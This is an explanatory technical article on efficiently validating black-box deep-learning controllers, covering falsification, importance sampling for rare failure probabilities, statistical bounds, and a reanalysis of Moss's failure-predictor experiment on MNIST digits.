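# Searching for weaknesses to validate deep-learning controllers efficiently

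## What it means to validate a controller that can only be run and observed

A controller is a program that repeatedly turns observations into actions while the machine it steers is running. In a deep-learning controller, a neural network turns camera images or other sensor readings into steering, braking or rudder commands. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) describe such controllers as tremendously popular and often uncertified. Validating a controller means finding out whether it behaves safely in its intended setting.

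Reading a network's weights seldom helps to validate the controller, so testers usually treat it as a black box, running it on inputs they choose and observing what it does without looking inside. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, also apply the term to systems whose inner workings are known but too complex to reason about. A manufacturer that has every weight of its own network may therefore still have to test it as a black box. Each run takes time or money, and a good controller rarely fails, so testers need to choose their runs well. Weakness search is a family of methods that do this by using the failures seen so far, or a model of them, to pick the next tests instead of drawing them at random.

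### A controller in closed loop

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a small network to keep a Cessna 208B on a taxiway in the X-Plane 11 flight simulator. Once a second, a camera on the right wing takes a picture, and software shrinks it to a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels. The network uses that image to estimate the aircraft's distance d from the centre line, in metres, and its heading angle θ, in degrees. The rudder command is then r = 0.015d + 0.008θ.

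Each command moves the aircraft, which changes the next image and therefore the next command. Engineers call this a closed loop. It makes testing harder because a wrong estimate on one image may do no harm, if the next image corrects it, or may put the aircraft somewhere that makes later estimates worse. Checking the network one image at a time cannot distinguish these cases, which is Julian and colleagues' main criticism of earlier work on image networks.

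They first ran 400 random simulations under four kinds of cloud cover, starting the aircraft up to 5 m off the centre line and up to 20° off course. After 20 seconds, the worst of the 400 was about 1 m from the centre. These simulations used a clean taxiway, but real ones have skid marks, puddles and spots of paint. When they then searched for small changes to the images, they found sequences of changes that steered the aircraft off the taxiway.

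### Failures need a requirement, and failure rates need a distribution

Somebody has to define what counts as a failure. Julian and colleagues set the limit at 10 m from the centre, so an aircraft that strayed 9 m passed. Corso and colleagues define a failure as any violation of a stated specification, and many testers write the specification in temporal logic, a notation for claims about quantities that change over time. One of the survey's examples covers near collisions between aircraft: □ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100). This means that the horizontal separation must never be under 500 feet while the vertical separation is under 100 feet.

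Engineers would have a stated requirement before writing conventional software, but they may not have one for a learned controller. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, point out that in machine learning the training data become the de facto requirements. Testers cannot check a run against a set of examples, so they have to supply a requirement separately. It will usually concern the surroundings as much as the machine. For example, "the car shall not collide with a pedestrian" concerns both the car and the pedestrian, and read literally it also rules out a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

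A requirement is enough to judge a single run, but how often the controller fails also depends on how often each condition occurs in use, which the operating distribution specifies. The failure probability is the chance of a failure when conditions are drawn from that distribution. Corso and colleagues note that testers build the distribution from expert knowledge or recorded data, and both methods involve choices. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a car approaching a crosswalk and gave the pedestrian random accelerations that average zero, which amounts to assuming that people on average hold their course. They concede that real pedestrians' movements depend on where the car is and how much attention the pedestrians are paying. Changing the pedestrian model changes the failure probability, even if the car and the requirement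 stay the same.

The distribution is also why rare failures escape notice. If the conditions that cause a crash all lie in its thin tail, ordinary sampling may use almost the whole budget on safe and uninformative cases, according to DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*.

### Three tasks at one crosswalk

Corso and colleagues divide safety validation into three tasks, and a crosswalk example can illustrate all of them. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car starts 35 m from the crossing at 11.7 m/s, and a pedestrian starts 4 m short of the middle of the lane, walking at 1.5 m/s. If neither changed speed, the pedestrian would reach mid-lane after about 2.7 seconds and the car would arrive at about 3.0, so the car has to stop. Fairly gentle braking, at a steady 2 m/s², is enough. The tester can vary the pedestrian's acceleration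 and the errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and velocity. Anything a tester varies to provoke a failure is called a disturbance.

Write x for a full sequence of disturbances, p(x) for its likelihood under the operating distribution, f(x) for the run that results, and ψ for the set of runs that meet the requirement. The tasks are then:

- Falsification: find any x such that f(x) ∉ ψ. At the crosswalk, this means any collision at all.
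- Most-likely failure analysis: among all x with f(x) ∉ ψ, find the one with the largest p(x). This is the collision that takes the least unusual behaviour from the pedestrian and the sensors.
- Failure probability estimation: compute P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], where the bracketed term is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. This is the share of all crossings that end in a collision.

An example with invented figures shows the difference. Suppose that in 98.9% of crossings the pedestrian holds course and the car stops. In 0.6% the pedestrian suddenly speeds up at the kerb, in 0.3% the sensor places the pedestrian too far back, and in 0.2% both happen. The car hits the pedestrian in all three cases. Falsification ends once the tester finds any one of these collisions, even the rarest. The most likely failure is the sudden burst of speed, at 0.6%. The failure probability is the sum of all three,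 1.1%, or nearly double the likelihood of that single failure. The gap between these two quantities is worse in an actual simulator, because disturbances vary continuously and the likelihood of one exact sequence is a density, which can be used to rank failures but not to measure risk.

Falsification is the easiest task to set up because it needs no operating distribution, but it may return a failure in which a pedestrian moves as no person would. Looking for the most likely failure guards against this to the extent that p is realistic. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that both searches tend to settle on a single failure and leave the others unexplored. According to *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), estimating the failure probability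 also accomplishes the other two tasks, since mapping all the failures involves finding some, and the tester can then pick out the most likely. This is right in principle, but Corso and colleagues observe that the usual estimators for rare failures need many examples of failure before they work well, so a tester with a slow simulator may have to begin with falsification.

The crosswalk example illustrates the tasks well, but it provides no evidence about learned controllers. The car in Koren and colleagues' experiments ran a hand-written driving model with no neural network, and the model ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the model is unsafe.

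### What the tester can search over

The methods differ in what they let the tester choose, and this affects what a failure means when one turns up.

The simplest case is a stored collection of inputs. Moss, in *Adversarial Weakness Recognition for Efficient Black-Box Validation*, searched the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for the ones that a classifier gets wrong. A person has already labelled each image, so the requirement is that the classifier's answer match the label. The search can avoid running the classifier on every image. It cannot find failures outside the collection, and nothing the classifier does affects which image comes next.

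The second possibility is for the tester to set the starting conditions, let the controller run, and look at how the episode ends. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this with a simulated racing car and a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing. For the car, they chose the shape of the track and counted any contact with a wall as a failure. For the humanoid, they chose the initial joint angles and counted a failure when its head dropped below a set height. The loop is closed in both cases, but chance affects what happens after the start, so the same starting condition can end well on one run and badly on the next. A starting condition x therefore has a failure probability, f*(x) = P(failure | x), whereas a fixed classifier is simply right or wrong about a stored image.

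The tester can also interfere at every step, which means searching over whole sequences of disturbances. In Koren and colleagues' crosswalk scenario, each pedestrian contributes six numbers per time step: two for acceleration and four for sensor error. They found that an episode had to last at least 100 steps to cover the encounter, so one test is a list of at least 600 numbers, or 1,200 with a second pedestrian. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode. But the disturbances fix everything that would otherwise be random. Replaying the same list therefore reproduces the same crash, and an engineer can step through it.

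A search can combine starting conditions and sequences, but at first this was inefficient. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) report in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* that their earlier search program had to be run again for every starting position, without using what it had learned about similar ones.

### The loop common to weakness searches

Despite these differences, the procedure is much the same. The tester runs some tests, learns from the failures or near misses which conditions look dangerous, uses that to choose the next tests, and repeats. At the crosswalk, a first batch of runs might show that the car comes closest to a collision when the pedestrian starts near the kerb and the sensor underestimates their speed. The second batch would concentrate on such cases.

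The methods differ in how they use the results of one round to choose tests for the next. Moss uses a failure predictor, a learned model that takes little compute and estimates, before a test is run, how likely it is to end in failure. Uesato and colleagues also use one. They draw a batch of starting conditions, run only the one that the predictor rates most likely to fail, and repeat. Koren and colleagues instead train a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and reward, to pick disturbances that bring about a likely collision.

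A controller that rarely fails gives a failure predictor few examples to learn from, so Uesato and colleagues trained theirs on earlier versions of the same controller, which failed more often. This assumes that the final version fails in related ways.

A bad predictor wastes tests but does not produce false reports, because the tester records a failure only after running the system and seeing one. A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret. The controller may be safe, or the predictor may have directed every test away from the conditions where the controller fails. In a plain-language companion to the survey, the Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how sure a tester can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found. The share of chosen tests that fail does not give the failure probability either, since the tester chose them for being dangerous. To estimate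 the true probability, the tester has to correct for how the tests were selected.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The model is usually an image classifier, which misclassifies an image after a change to the pixels that a person would barely notice. The Alan Turing Institute's *Adversarial Robustness Testing* distinguishes attackers who have full access to the model from those who may see only its inputs and outputs. According to Downing and Bultan's *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, researchers most often test for this weakness by checking whether any misclassified input exists within a small region around a correctly classified one. For a network that outputs a number, such as a rudder command, the corresponding condition from Julian and colleagues is that the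 output must change by less than ε if every pixel changes by less than δ.

### What formal verification offers

Formal verification can prove mathematically that a system meets its requirement under every condition in a model, or find a specific case in which it does not. The proof has to account for every possible execution, which is feasible for small networks but generally not for those with millions of parameters. Verifying a closed-loop system also requires an adequate mathematical model of the environment, which is very hard to write for a camera looking at a real taxiway.

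*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) offers one way round the second obstacle, using a generative model to produce the images that a taxiing controller would otherwise get from its camera. A proof obtained this way covers only the images the generator can produce. Before attempting the proof, the researchers simulated the aircraft from nine starting positions. Every run stayed on the runway and converged to near its centre, but the researchers noted that these runs guarantee nothing about others. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) still describes this trade-off, with simulation being scalable but not exhaustive, and formal verification exhaustive but less scalable.

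### Where the name comes from

"Adversarial weakness recognition" is the title of the digit project, which Robert J. Moss wrote for a deep-learning course at Stanford University in autumn 2020. The "adversary" is the failure predictor, which selects images from the set without altering them. Moss (2021) reused the name for a chapter of his master's thesis, *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, and described the method there as one for systems that do not make decisions in sequence. Because a closed-loop controller does make decisions in sequence, and the first test of the idea under this name was on a digit classifier, the evidence on controllers has to come from elsewhere. One source is the work of Uesato and colleagues, who had trained failure predictors for simulated driving and balancing two years before Moss's project.

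## What probability theory says a guided search can save

Suppose a tester draws the conditions of every test at random from the operating distribution, and the controller fails each test with probability p. If the tests are independent, all N of them pass with probability (1 − p)^N. Most of what we can conclude from theory about weakness search follows from how slowly this probability shrinks as N grows when p is small.

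### What random testing costs

To rule out a failure probability of p with 95% confidence, a tester needs to run N tests without a failure, where N is large enough that a system failing at that rate would pass them all at most 5% of the time. That means (1 − p)^N ≤ 0.05, or N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the tester needs roughly 3/p tests.

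The simulated humanoid that Uesato and colleagues tested fell about once in 110,000 episodes, after training for slightly under 300,000. With p = 1/110,000 and N = 300,000, the chance of seeing no fall is about e^(−2.73), or 6.5%. So a tester who ran 300,000 episodes, more than the developers used for training, would still have about a 6.5% chance of concluding that the humanoid never falls. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 330,000 episodes.

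Shorter runs are much less informative. A run of c/p tests misses every failure with probability close to e^(−c), which is 37% for 1/p tests and 13.5% for 2/p. Uesato and colleagues' appendix mistakenly puts the second figure above 50%, although the limit stated just before it gives 13.5%. They also give the example of a car company that cannot accept more than one crash per 100 million miles, and say it would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident of meeting that limit. By the same formula, a car exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of covering that distance without a crash, and 95% confidence takes 300 million miles without one.

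*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems to a far stricter target, aviation's standard for critical functions, which allows a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the 3/p rule, this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of operation. Levy and Perl hope to need less by fitting a normal distribution to the network's confidence in its best wrong answer and reading the failure probability off the tail. But they then average over many inputs and bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value. Corso and colleagues give the version for a run without failures: the chance that p is at least p₀ is no more than 2e^(−2Np₀²). Because p₀ is squared, this bound requires far more samples when failures are rare. For the humanoid, it would require about 22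 billion failure-free episodes instead of 330,000. For 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it takes more than 2 × 10¹⁸ samples, so the Hoeffding step cancels the savings from the fitted distribution. The fit is also doubtful at that level. Levy and Perl cite a check against exact counts in which the estimates were off by less than 1%, which is good agreement but doesn't show that they are accurate to the ninth decimal place.

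Measuring a failure probability takes more tests than ruling one out. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) show that N ≥ (1 − p)/(p δ ε²) random tests are enough to estimate a failure probability p to within a fraction ε of its true value with probability 1 − δ. Getting within half of the true value 95% of the time takes about 80/p tests, or 8.8 million episodes for the humanoid. This number is somewhat higher than necessary, but the number of tests scales with 1/p for any method that samples at random.

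### The most a predictor can save

Suppose a failure predictor chooses the tests with precision q, meaning that a fraction q of the tests it selects end in failure. Random testing finds one failure per 1/p tests on average, and guided testing finds one per 1/q, so the guided search finds failures q/p times as often. Since q is at most 1, the gain is at most 1/p.

| Failure probability p | Random tests for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Gain at 50% precision | Ceiling on the gain, 1/p |
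|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 12 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 0.07 | 42 | 7.1 | 14.3 |
| 1/110,000 | about 330,000 | 55,000 | 110,000 |

When a classifier gets 23% of its images wrong, a guided search can save little, because a tester who picks a dozen images at random will almost certainly find an error. This limits what a result such as Moss's on digits can show, however precise his predictor was. A guided search can save much more on the humanoid, where failures are rare, but their rarity also makes high precision much harder to reach.

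Bayes' rule shows how much harder. Let r be the predictor's recall, the share of real failures that it flags, and a its false-alarm rate, the share of safe conditions that it flags by mistake. Then

q = rp / (rp + a(1 − p)),

and when p is much smaller than a, the gain q/p is close to r/a. Take a predictor that flags 90% of the humanoid's falls and only 1% of its safe starts. That sounds excellent, but its precision is 0.08%, because safe starts are so common that even 1% of them swamp the real failures. It still finds falls 90 times as often as chance does, which is a very useful gain and less than a thousandth of the ceiling. To get near the ceiling, the predictor would need a false-alarm rate well below one in 110,000.

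The ceiling counts only tests of the system. It excludes the effort of finding the failures needed to train the predictor, and it gives the hundredth copy of a failure the same value as the first.

### The best place to look for a failure

If the tester knew f*(x), the failure probability of each starting condition x, the fastest way to find a failure would be to repeatedly run the condition where f* is largest. Uesato and colleagues state this as a proposition and leave the proof to the reader, but it is short. If m is the largest value of f*, no test can fail with probability greater than m, whatever happened in earlier tests. Every strategy therefore needs at least 1/m tests on average to find a failure, and repeating the worst condition needs exactly 1/m on average. For the same reason, precision cannot exceed m, so the true upper limit on the gain is m/p.

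Testers have only an estimate f, which can be wrong. If the system never fails under the condition where f is highest, a search that follows this rule goes on forever. Uesato and colleagues guard against this by choosing from a fresh batch of conditions for every test, which slows the search somewhat.

### The best places to test when measuring a rate

To estimate the failure probability, a tester has to test more widely and correct for the choice of tests. Importance sampling does both. The tester draws conditions x from a chosen sampling density s(x) instead of the operating density p(x), and weights each result by w(x) = p(x)/s(x). A condition tested ten times as often as it occurs in operation therefore has a weight of one tenth. The estimate is the average of wC over n tests, where C is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes.

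On average this gives the right answer. The expected value of wC is

Σ s(x) · [p(x)/s(x)] · f*(x) = Σ p(x) f*(x) = p,

with integrals in place of sums if the conditions are continuous. The only requirement is that s(x) be above zero wherever a failure is possible. The choice of s therefore affects how much the estimate scatters but not where it is centred.

The best s is the one with the least scatter. Since C is 0 or 1, C² = C, and the variance of the estimate is (A − p²)/n, where

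A = Σ p(x)² f*(x) / s(x).

The tester has to make A as small as possible while keeping Σ s(x) = 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ p(x)√f*(x))² ≤ [Σ p(x)² f*(x)/s(x)] · [Σ s(x)] = A.

The left side does not depend on s, so A can never go below it. The two sides are equal when s(x) is proportional to p(x)√f*(x), the operating density times the square root of the failure chance. This choice of s is the best sampling density, and it gives the smallest possible variance, [(Σ p(x)√f*(x))² − p²]/n.

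Uesato and colleagues prove this for outcomes that are either failure or success, and call the general case an interesting open question. Chen and Choe had answered it a year earlier in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017). If the tester wants to average a function g of a measured outcome V, such as the load on a wind turbine, the best density is proportional to p(x) times the square root of the average of g(V)² under condition x. When g is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, this becomes the rule above.

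### A worked example with two conditions

In an invented example, a car approaches a crosswalk in clear air 99% of the time and hits the pedestrian on one in 10,000 of those approaches. The other 1% of approaches are in fog, and the car hits the pedestrian on one in four of them. The overall failure probability is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0026, or about 0.26%.

The square roots of the failure chances are 0.01 for clear air and 0.5 for fog. Multiplying each by how often its condition occurs gives 0.0099 and 0.005, so the tester should run about 66% of the tests in clear air and 34% in fog. The table compares this split with two other rules. The error is the standard error of the estimate after 10,000 tests, as a share of the true value.

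| Sampling rule | Tests in fog | Tests that fail | Error after 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating density (random testing) | 1% | 0.26% | 20% |
| Operating density × √(failure chance) | 34% | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Operating density × failure chance | 96% | 24% | 20% |

Random testing needs 12 times as many tests to match the square-root rule. The third rule does no better than random testing, although it seems natural to test each condition in proportion to how many failures it contributes. This rule puts so few tests in clear air that a single collision there has a weight of 26 and distorts the estimate.

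If s(x) is proportional to p(x)f*(x)^α, then A equals the average of f*^α times the average of f*^(1−α), both taken over the operating distribution, so replacing α with 1 − α leaves A unchanged. Random testing (α = 0) and the third rule (α = 1) therefore have exactly the same variance whenever every condition has some chance of failure, and the best value is α = 1/2. Uesato and colleagues leave α adjustable because a larger value may work better when the predictor overestimates the chance of failure, and a smaller value when it underestimates it.

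The square root disappears if each condition either always fails or never does. The best density is then the operating density restricted to the failures, and Corso and colleagues point out that it gives an estimate with zero variance. Every test drawn from it fails and has weight p, so a single test would give the exact answer, but building that density requires already knowing p. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies importance sampling to rare errors by language models, gives the formula without the square root. That formula is correct for a model that always answers the same question the same way. If the answers vary from run to run, it is the third rule in the table.

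A guided search also saves much more when the goal is to find a collision than when it is to measure how often collisions happen. A tester who only wanted a collision would test only in the fog and find one 96 times as often as by chance. The same gap appears with Uesato and colleagues' humanoid, where the savings were roughly 3,100-fold for finding a fall and 34-fold for estimating the fall rate.

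### Getting close to the best density

Sampling from the square-root density is easy once the tester has a predictor f. Uesato and colleagues draw conditions from the operating distribution, keep each with probability √f(x), and run only those they keep in the simulator. Each failure adds 1/√f(x) to a running total. To estimate the failure probability, they divide the total by the number of tests and multiply by the average of √f over many draws from the operating distribution. Computing that average requires no runs of the system. If f is too high by a factor of two everywhere, the error cancels, so the predictor only has to get the relative danger of different conditions right.

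The tests needed to learn f come out of the same budget. Chen and Choe divide that budget into a pilot stage, which estimates the failure chance, and a main stage, which samples from the resulting density. If the tester knows the form of the failure chance and only has to fit its parameters, the best pilot size grows as n^(2/3), so its share of the budget shrinks as n grows. If the tester has to learn the function from scratch with kernel regression, which averages the results of nearby tests, the pilot grows roughly as (n/log n)^((d+4)/(d+6)), where d is the number of quantities that describe a condition. The exponent is 0.75 for two quantities and 0.997 for the 600 that describe one crosswalk episode in Koren and colleagues' setup, where the pilot would use nearly the whole budget. These exponents also assume that the pilot contains failures to learn from, which an ordinary pilot usually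 would not for a system like the humanoid.

In *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, Renganathan and Booth (2026) use every run to improve both the failure model and the sampling density, which avoids splitting the budget between them. They prove that the sampling density converges to the zero-variance density. Their method needs a numerical score for how close each run came to failure, whereas Uesato and colleagues had only pass or fail results. The proof covers only long-run convergence, so a tester cannot use it to work out how far off the estimate is after 500 runs.

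### Why a collection of failures is not a rate

Under the square-root rule in the fog example, 8.4% of tests end in a collision. Reporting that as the failure rate would overstate it by a factor of 32. Weighting the failures corrects this. In 10,000 tests, about 3,356 take place in fog and 839 of those fail, each with a weight of 0.0298, which adds 25 to the weighted total. Failures in clear air add about 1 more. Dividing 26 by 10,000 gives a failure rate of 0.26%.

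The correction requires the tester to know how likely the search was to pick each condition. Many searches don't provide these probabilities, because they were built to find failures and don't record them. A tester could calculate them for a search that picks the highest-rated condition in a batch of 1,000, but a condition the predictor rates as average would have almost no chance of being picked, and its weight would be extremely large if it were.

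### When the predictor misses a region

Undercounting is harder to detect than overcounting. Arief and colleagues illustrate it with a single disturbance X that follows the standard normal distribution. The system fails if X is at least γ or at most −kγ. The tester knows only about the first kind of failure and samples from a normal distribution centred on γ.

If X is a sensor error, with γ = 4 and k = 0.75, the system fails when the reading is at least 4 standard deviations too high or 3 too low. The true failure probability is 0.00138, nearly all of it from low readings. The tester's samples cluster around 4 and reach −3 only about once in 780 billion tests, so the estimate settles at 0.0000317, about 1/44 of the true value.

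This estimate is technically unbiased. The sampling density is above zero everywhere, and if a low reading turned up, its weight of nearly 500 million would pull the average back up. Averaged over all possible test campaigns, the estimate is correct, but nearly every campaign anyone could run would give an estimate that is far too low.

The usual warning signs do not help. Corso and colleagues advise testers to watch for large weights, which indicate a poorly chosen sampling density, but here the large weight never appears. Arief and colleagues prove that the scatter in the results is also likely to look acceptable, so the tester sees a steady estimate with a modest error bar. They warn that the standard cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a family of distributions to the most dangerous results so far, can mislead testers in the same way if the family is too simple to cover every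 group of failures.

This weakens one of Uesato and colleagues' arguments. They infer from the low variance of their estimates that their predictor covered all the important failures, since neglected failures would have made the variance very large. That is true of the actual variance, but a tester sees only the sample variance. Their comparison with millions of random episodes on the same systems is better evidence, but it is feasible only when p is large enough to measure by random testing. They accept that a predictor that misses some failures will often give too low an estimate, so they suggest running random testing alongside the guided estimator and using the random result if it finds several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone, but it does not protect against a missed region that is too rare for the random half to find.

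Arief and colleagues' own remedy is to seek an upper bound on the failure probability instead of an estimate. They train a neural network to mark out a region that contains every failure, then estimate the probability of that larger region. If the network is poor, the bound is looser but still valid. Their guarantee that the region contains every failure requires orthogonal monotonicity, which roughly means that pushing disturbances further in the dangerous direction never turns a failure into a pass. Some systems satisfy this, but the crosswalk may not. A pedestrian who speeds up a little may step in front of the car, but speeding up a lot would get them across before it arrives.

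### A bound for a finite number of tests

The most direct protection against blind spots is to keep drawing some tests from the operating distribution. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, sample from the mixture

s(x) = α g(x) + (1 − α) p(x),

where g is the guided density and α the share of tests it gets. Since s(x) is never less than (1 − α)p(x), no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses the same device, known as defensive sampling. With the weights capped, Dietrich and colleagues can adapt a standard inequality to get a guarantee that holds for any number of tests N. Let Z̄ be the average of the weighted results and V their sample variance. Then with probability at least 1 − β,

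p ≤ Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / [3(N − 1)(1 − α)].

The first term is the estimate, the second is a margin that shrinks as the guided density improves, and the third accounts for the true variance being unknown.

The guarantee assumes that the N draws are independent and come from one fixed mixture. A search that updates its predictor after every round breaks this assumption, so the tester has to finish learning, freeze g, and then draw a new set of tests for the bound. The tester must also be able to compute both densities, which is why Dietrich and colleagues use a simple shape for the failure-prone region and spread g evenly over it. The operating distribution p(x) also has to be right, because the bound applies only to failures under it.

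In the fog example, suppose g tests only in fog and α = 1/3, which comes very close to the square-root rule. After 10,000 tests, the bound typically gives an upper limit of 0.43% at 95% confidence. Ordinary random testing with an exact binomial bound would give a tighter limit of about 0.36%, even though the guided estimate has much less scatter. The guided limit is higher because of the bound's third term, which shrinks as N grows. By a million tests, the guided limit is 0.265% and the random one is 0.268%.

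Dietrich and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. For a simulated quadrotor that has to keep its height within limits, a million tests gave an upper bound on the failure probability of 0.0138 with guidance and 0.0143 without, against a true value of about 0.0137. The bound held even though the learned region missed some failures. On a simpler braking problem, the gap between the bound and the true value shrank almost as fast as 1/N, compared with 1/√N for random testing. The gap cannot keep shrinking that fast, because tests from the operating distribution keep producing safe runs and V never reaches zero, so the square-root term eventually dominates. Both systems failed in about 1% of runs, which is often enough for random testing to measure without guidance, and the bound has not yet been shown to help when failures are as rare as one in 110,000.

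Other bounds depend on how much the sampling and operating distributions differ. The standard one uses the χ²-divergence to measure this difference, and *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) extends it to cases where that divergence is infinite. Because these bounds hold for any quantity a tester might want to average, they are very loose for a good failure sampler. Such a sampler largely skips safe conditions, which makes the two distributions very different but does not harm the estimate.

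The mixture also lets us calculate how little a guided search proves when it finds no failures. Each test from the mixture fails with probability at least (1 − α)p, because a share 1 − α of the tests is ordinary random testing and the guided tests guarantee no additional failures. So N tests without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above about 3/((1 − α)N). Dietrich and colleagues' formula gives an even weaker bound of 8.6/((1 − α)N). If the predictor chooses 90% of the tests, supporting the same claim takes ten times as many failure-free tests as it would with random testing, and if the predictor chooses all of them, a result without failures supports no claim about p.

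## Experiments on a fixed set of images: predicting which ones a classifier gets wrong

Moss tested his failure predictor on 10,000 handwritten digits. Running a small classifier on all of them takes almost no time, so he could compare the failures the search found with the complete list, which is rarely possible with a controller. He reports that the predictor selects failures about three times as often as random choice. This comparison leaves out the runs needed to train the predictor, and counting them removes most of the advantage.

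### How the digit search works

The system under test is a network with one hidden layer of 32 units. It takes the 784 pixels of an image and outputs a score for each of the ten digits. Moss trained it on MNIST's 60,000 training images, and it gets 677 of the 10,000 test images wrong, an accuracy of about 93%. This accuracy is low for MNIST, and he notes that it leaves room to find failures.

Before the search starts, he trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from the code. Here the code is 64 numbers long. The autoencoder learns from the 10,000 test images without their labels, and its only goal is to make the rebuilt pixels match the originals. The failure predictor then works on the codes instead of the images. Each round of the search has five steps:

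1. Draw 500 images at random and split them into two halves of 250.
2. Run the classifier on the first half and mark each image as a failure or a success.
3. Train the failure predictor on those 250 codes and marks. It is a small network that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and it starts from the weights it had at the end of the previous round.
4. Apply the predictor to the second half and select every image that scores at least 0.5.
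5. Run the classifier on the selected images and record the ones it gets wrong.

Moss ran ten rounds, each with only about 17 failures and 233 successes in the training half. Always predicting "success" would therefore have been right 93% of the time without finding any failures. To prevent this, he duplicated each known failure ten times, giving roughly 170 failures against 233 successes. A missed failure then counts about ten times as much during training as a false alarm.

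The duplication also changes what the scores mean. If images of some kind fail with probability c, a predictor trained on ten copies of each failure tends towards a score of 10c/(10c + 1 − c). The score reaches 0.5 when c is 1/11, or about 9%. The average failure rate is 6.8%, so a threshold of 0.5 selects even images that look only slightly riskier than average, and we should expect many false alarms. To use these scores for importance sampling, a tester would first have to convert them back into probabilities.

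### What the predictor found

After the last round, Moss applied the predictor to all 10,000 images. It flagged 627, of which 153 were failures and 474 were false alarms. It missed the other 524 failures. Its precision was 0.24, compared with 0.06 for random choice, and its recall was 0.23.

For the same number of runs, the predictor found about 3.6 times as many failures as random choice would have. It picked 627 images and found 153 failures, whereas a random selection of 627 would have found about 42. Random choice had a higher recall in the same comparison, 0.47, because it picked nearly eight times as many images, about 4,900 judging by its precision and recall.

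The predictor also improved as it saw more failures. Moss measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC rose from 0.61 after one round to 0.71 after ten, with small drops along the way. After ten rounds, a success still outscored a failure in about three of every ten pairs.

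### Counting the training runs

The total number of runs includes the 250 in each round that only train the predictor. Moss does not work out the overall gain, but we can calculate it from his averages. On the second half of each round's images, the predictor's precision averaged 0.237 and its recall 0.324. That half contained about 17 failures, so the predictor caught about 5.5 of them by selecting about 23 images. Each round therefore took about 273 runs and found about 22 failures, 17 of them in the randomly chosen training half. Random testing would find about 18 failures in 273 runs, so using the predictor finds about 1.2 times as many.

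The gain is small because the predictor screens only 250 images after training on 250. Screening more images needs no more training runs, so the gain grows with the size of the pool. The figures in the table depend on precision and recall staying the same.

| Images screened per round | Classifier runs | Failures found | Failures in as many random runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (Moss's design) | 273 | 22 | 18 | 1.2 |
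| 1,000 | 343 | 39 | 23 | 1.7 |
| 5,000 | 713 | 127 | 48 | 2.6 |
| 100,000 | 9,501 | 2,213 | 643 | 3.4 |

The gain is at most the precision divided by the failure rate, 0.237/0.0677, or 3.5. The MNIST test set is too small for the gain to get near that limit. If a tester used 2,500 images for training, as many as Moss used over ten rounds, and then screened the remaining 7,500 with the final predictor, the gain would be about 1.4.

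Encoding an image and scoring the code takes about 14 times as many multiplications as running the digit classifier on it, based on the layer sizes that Moss gives. He chose MNIST because it is quick to experiment with, so this doesn't count against the idea. But the method can only save computing time on systems that take much more computation to run than the one he tested, such as a controller in a slow simulator.

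### How far the digit result can be trusted

The scores on the full set include images that the predictor had already trained on. If each round's draw was independent, the ten training halves contained about 2,240 different images, including about 150 failures. The predictor caught 153 failures in total, so it could have memorised nearly all of them. But its precision was almost the same within each round, where it was scored on the half of the draw held back from training. Only about a tenth of those images would have appeared in an earlier training half, so the predictor seems to have learned something about which digits are hard rather than just memorising failures.

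We know less about how well this would work elsewhere. The experiment used one classifier, no controller, and one sequence of ten rounds. Precision varied a lot between rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Moss also picked the threshold after comparing several, which requires labelled results that a tester would have to obtain.

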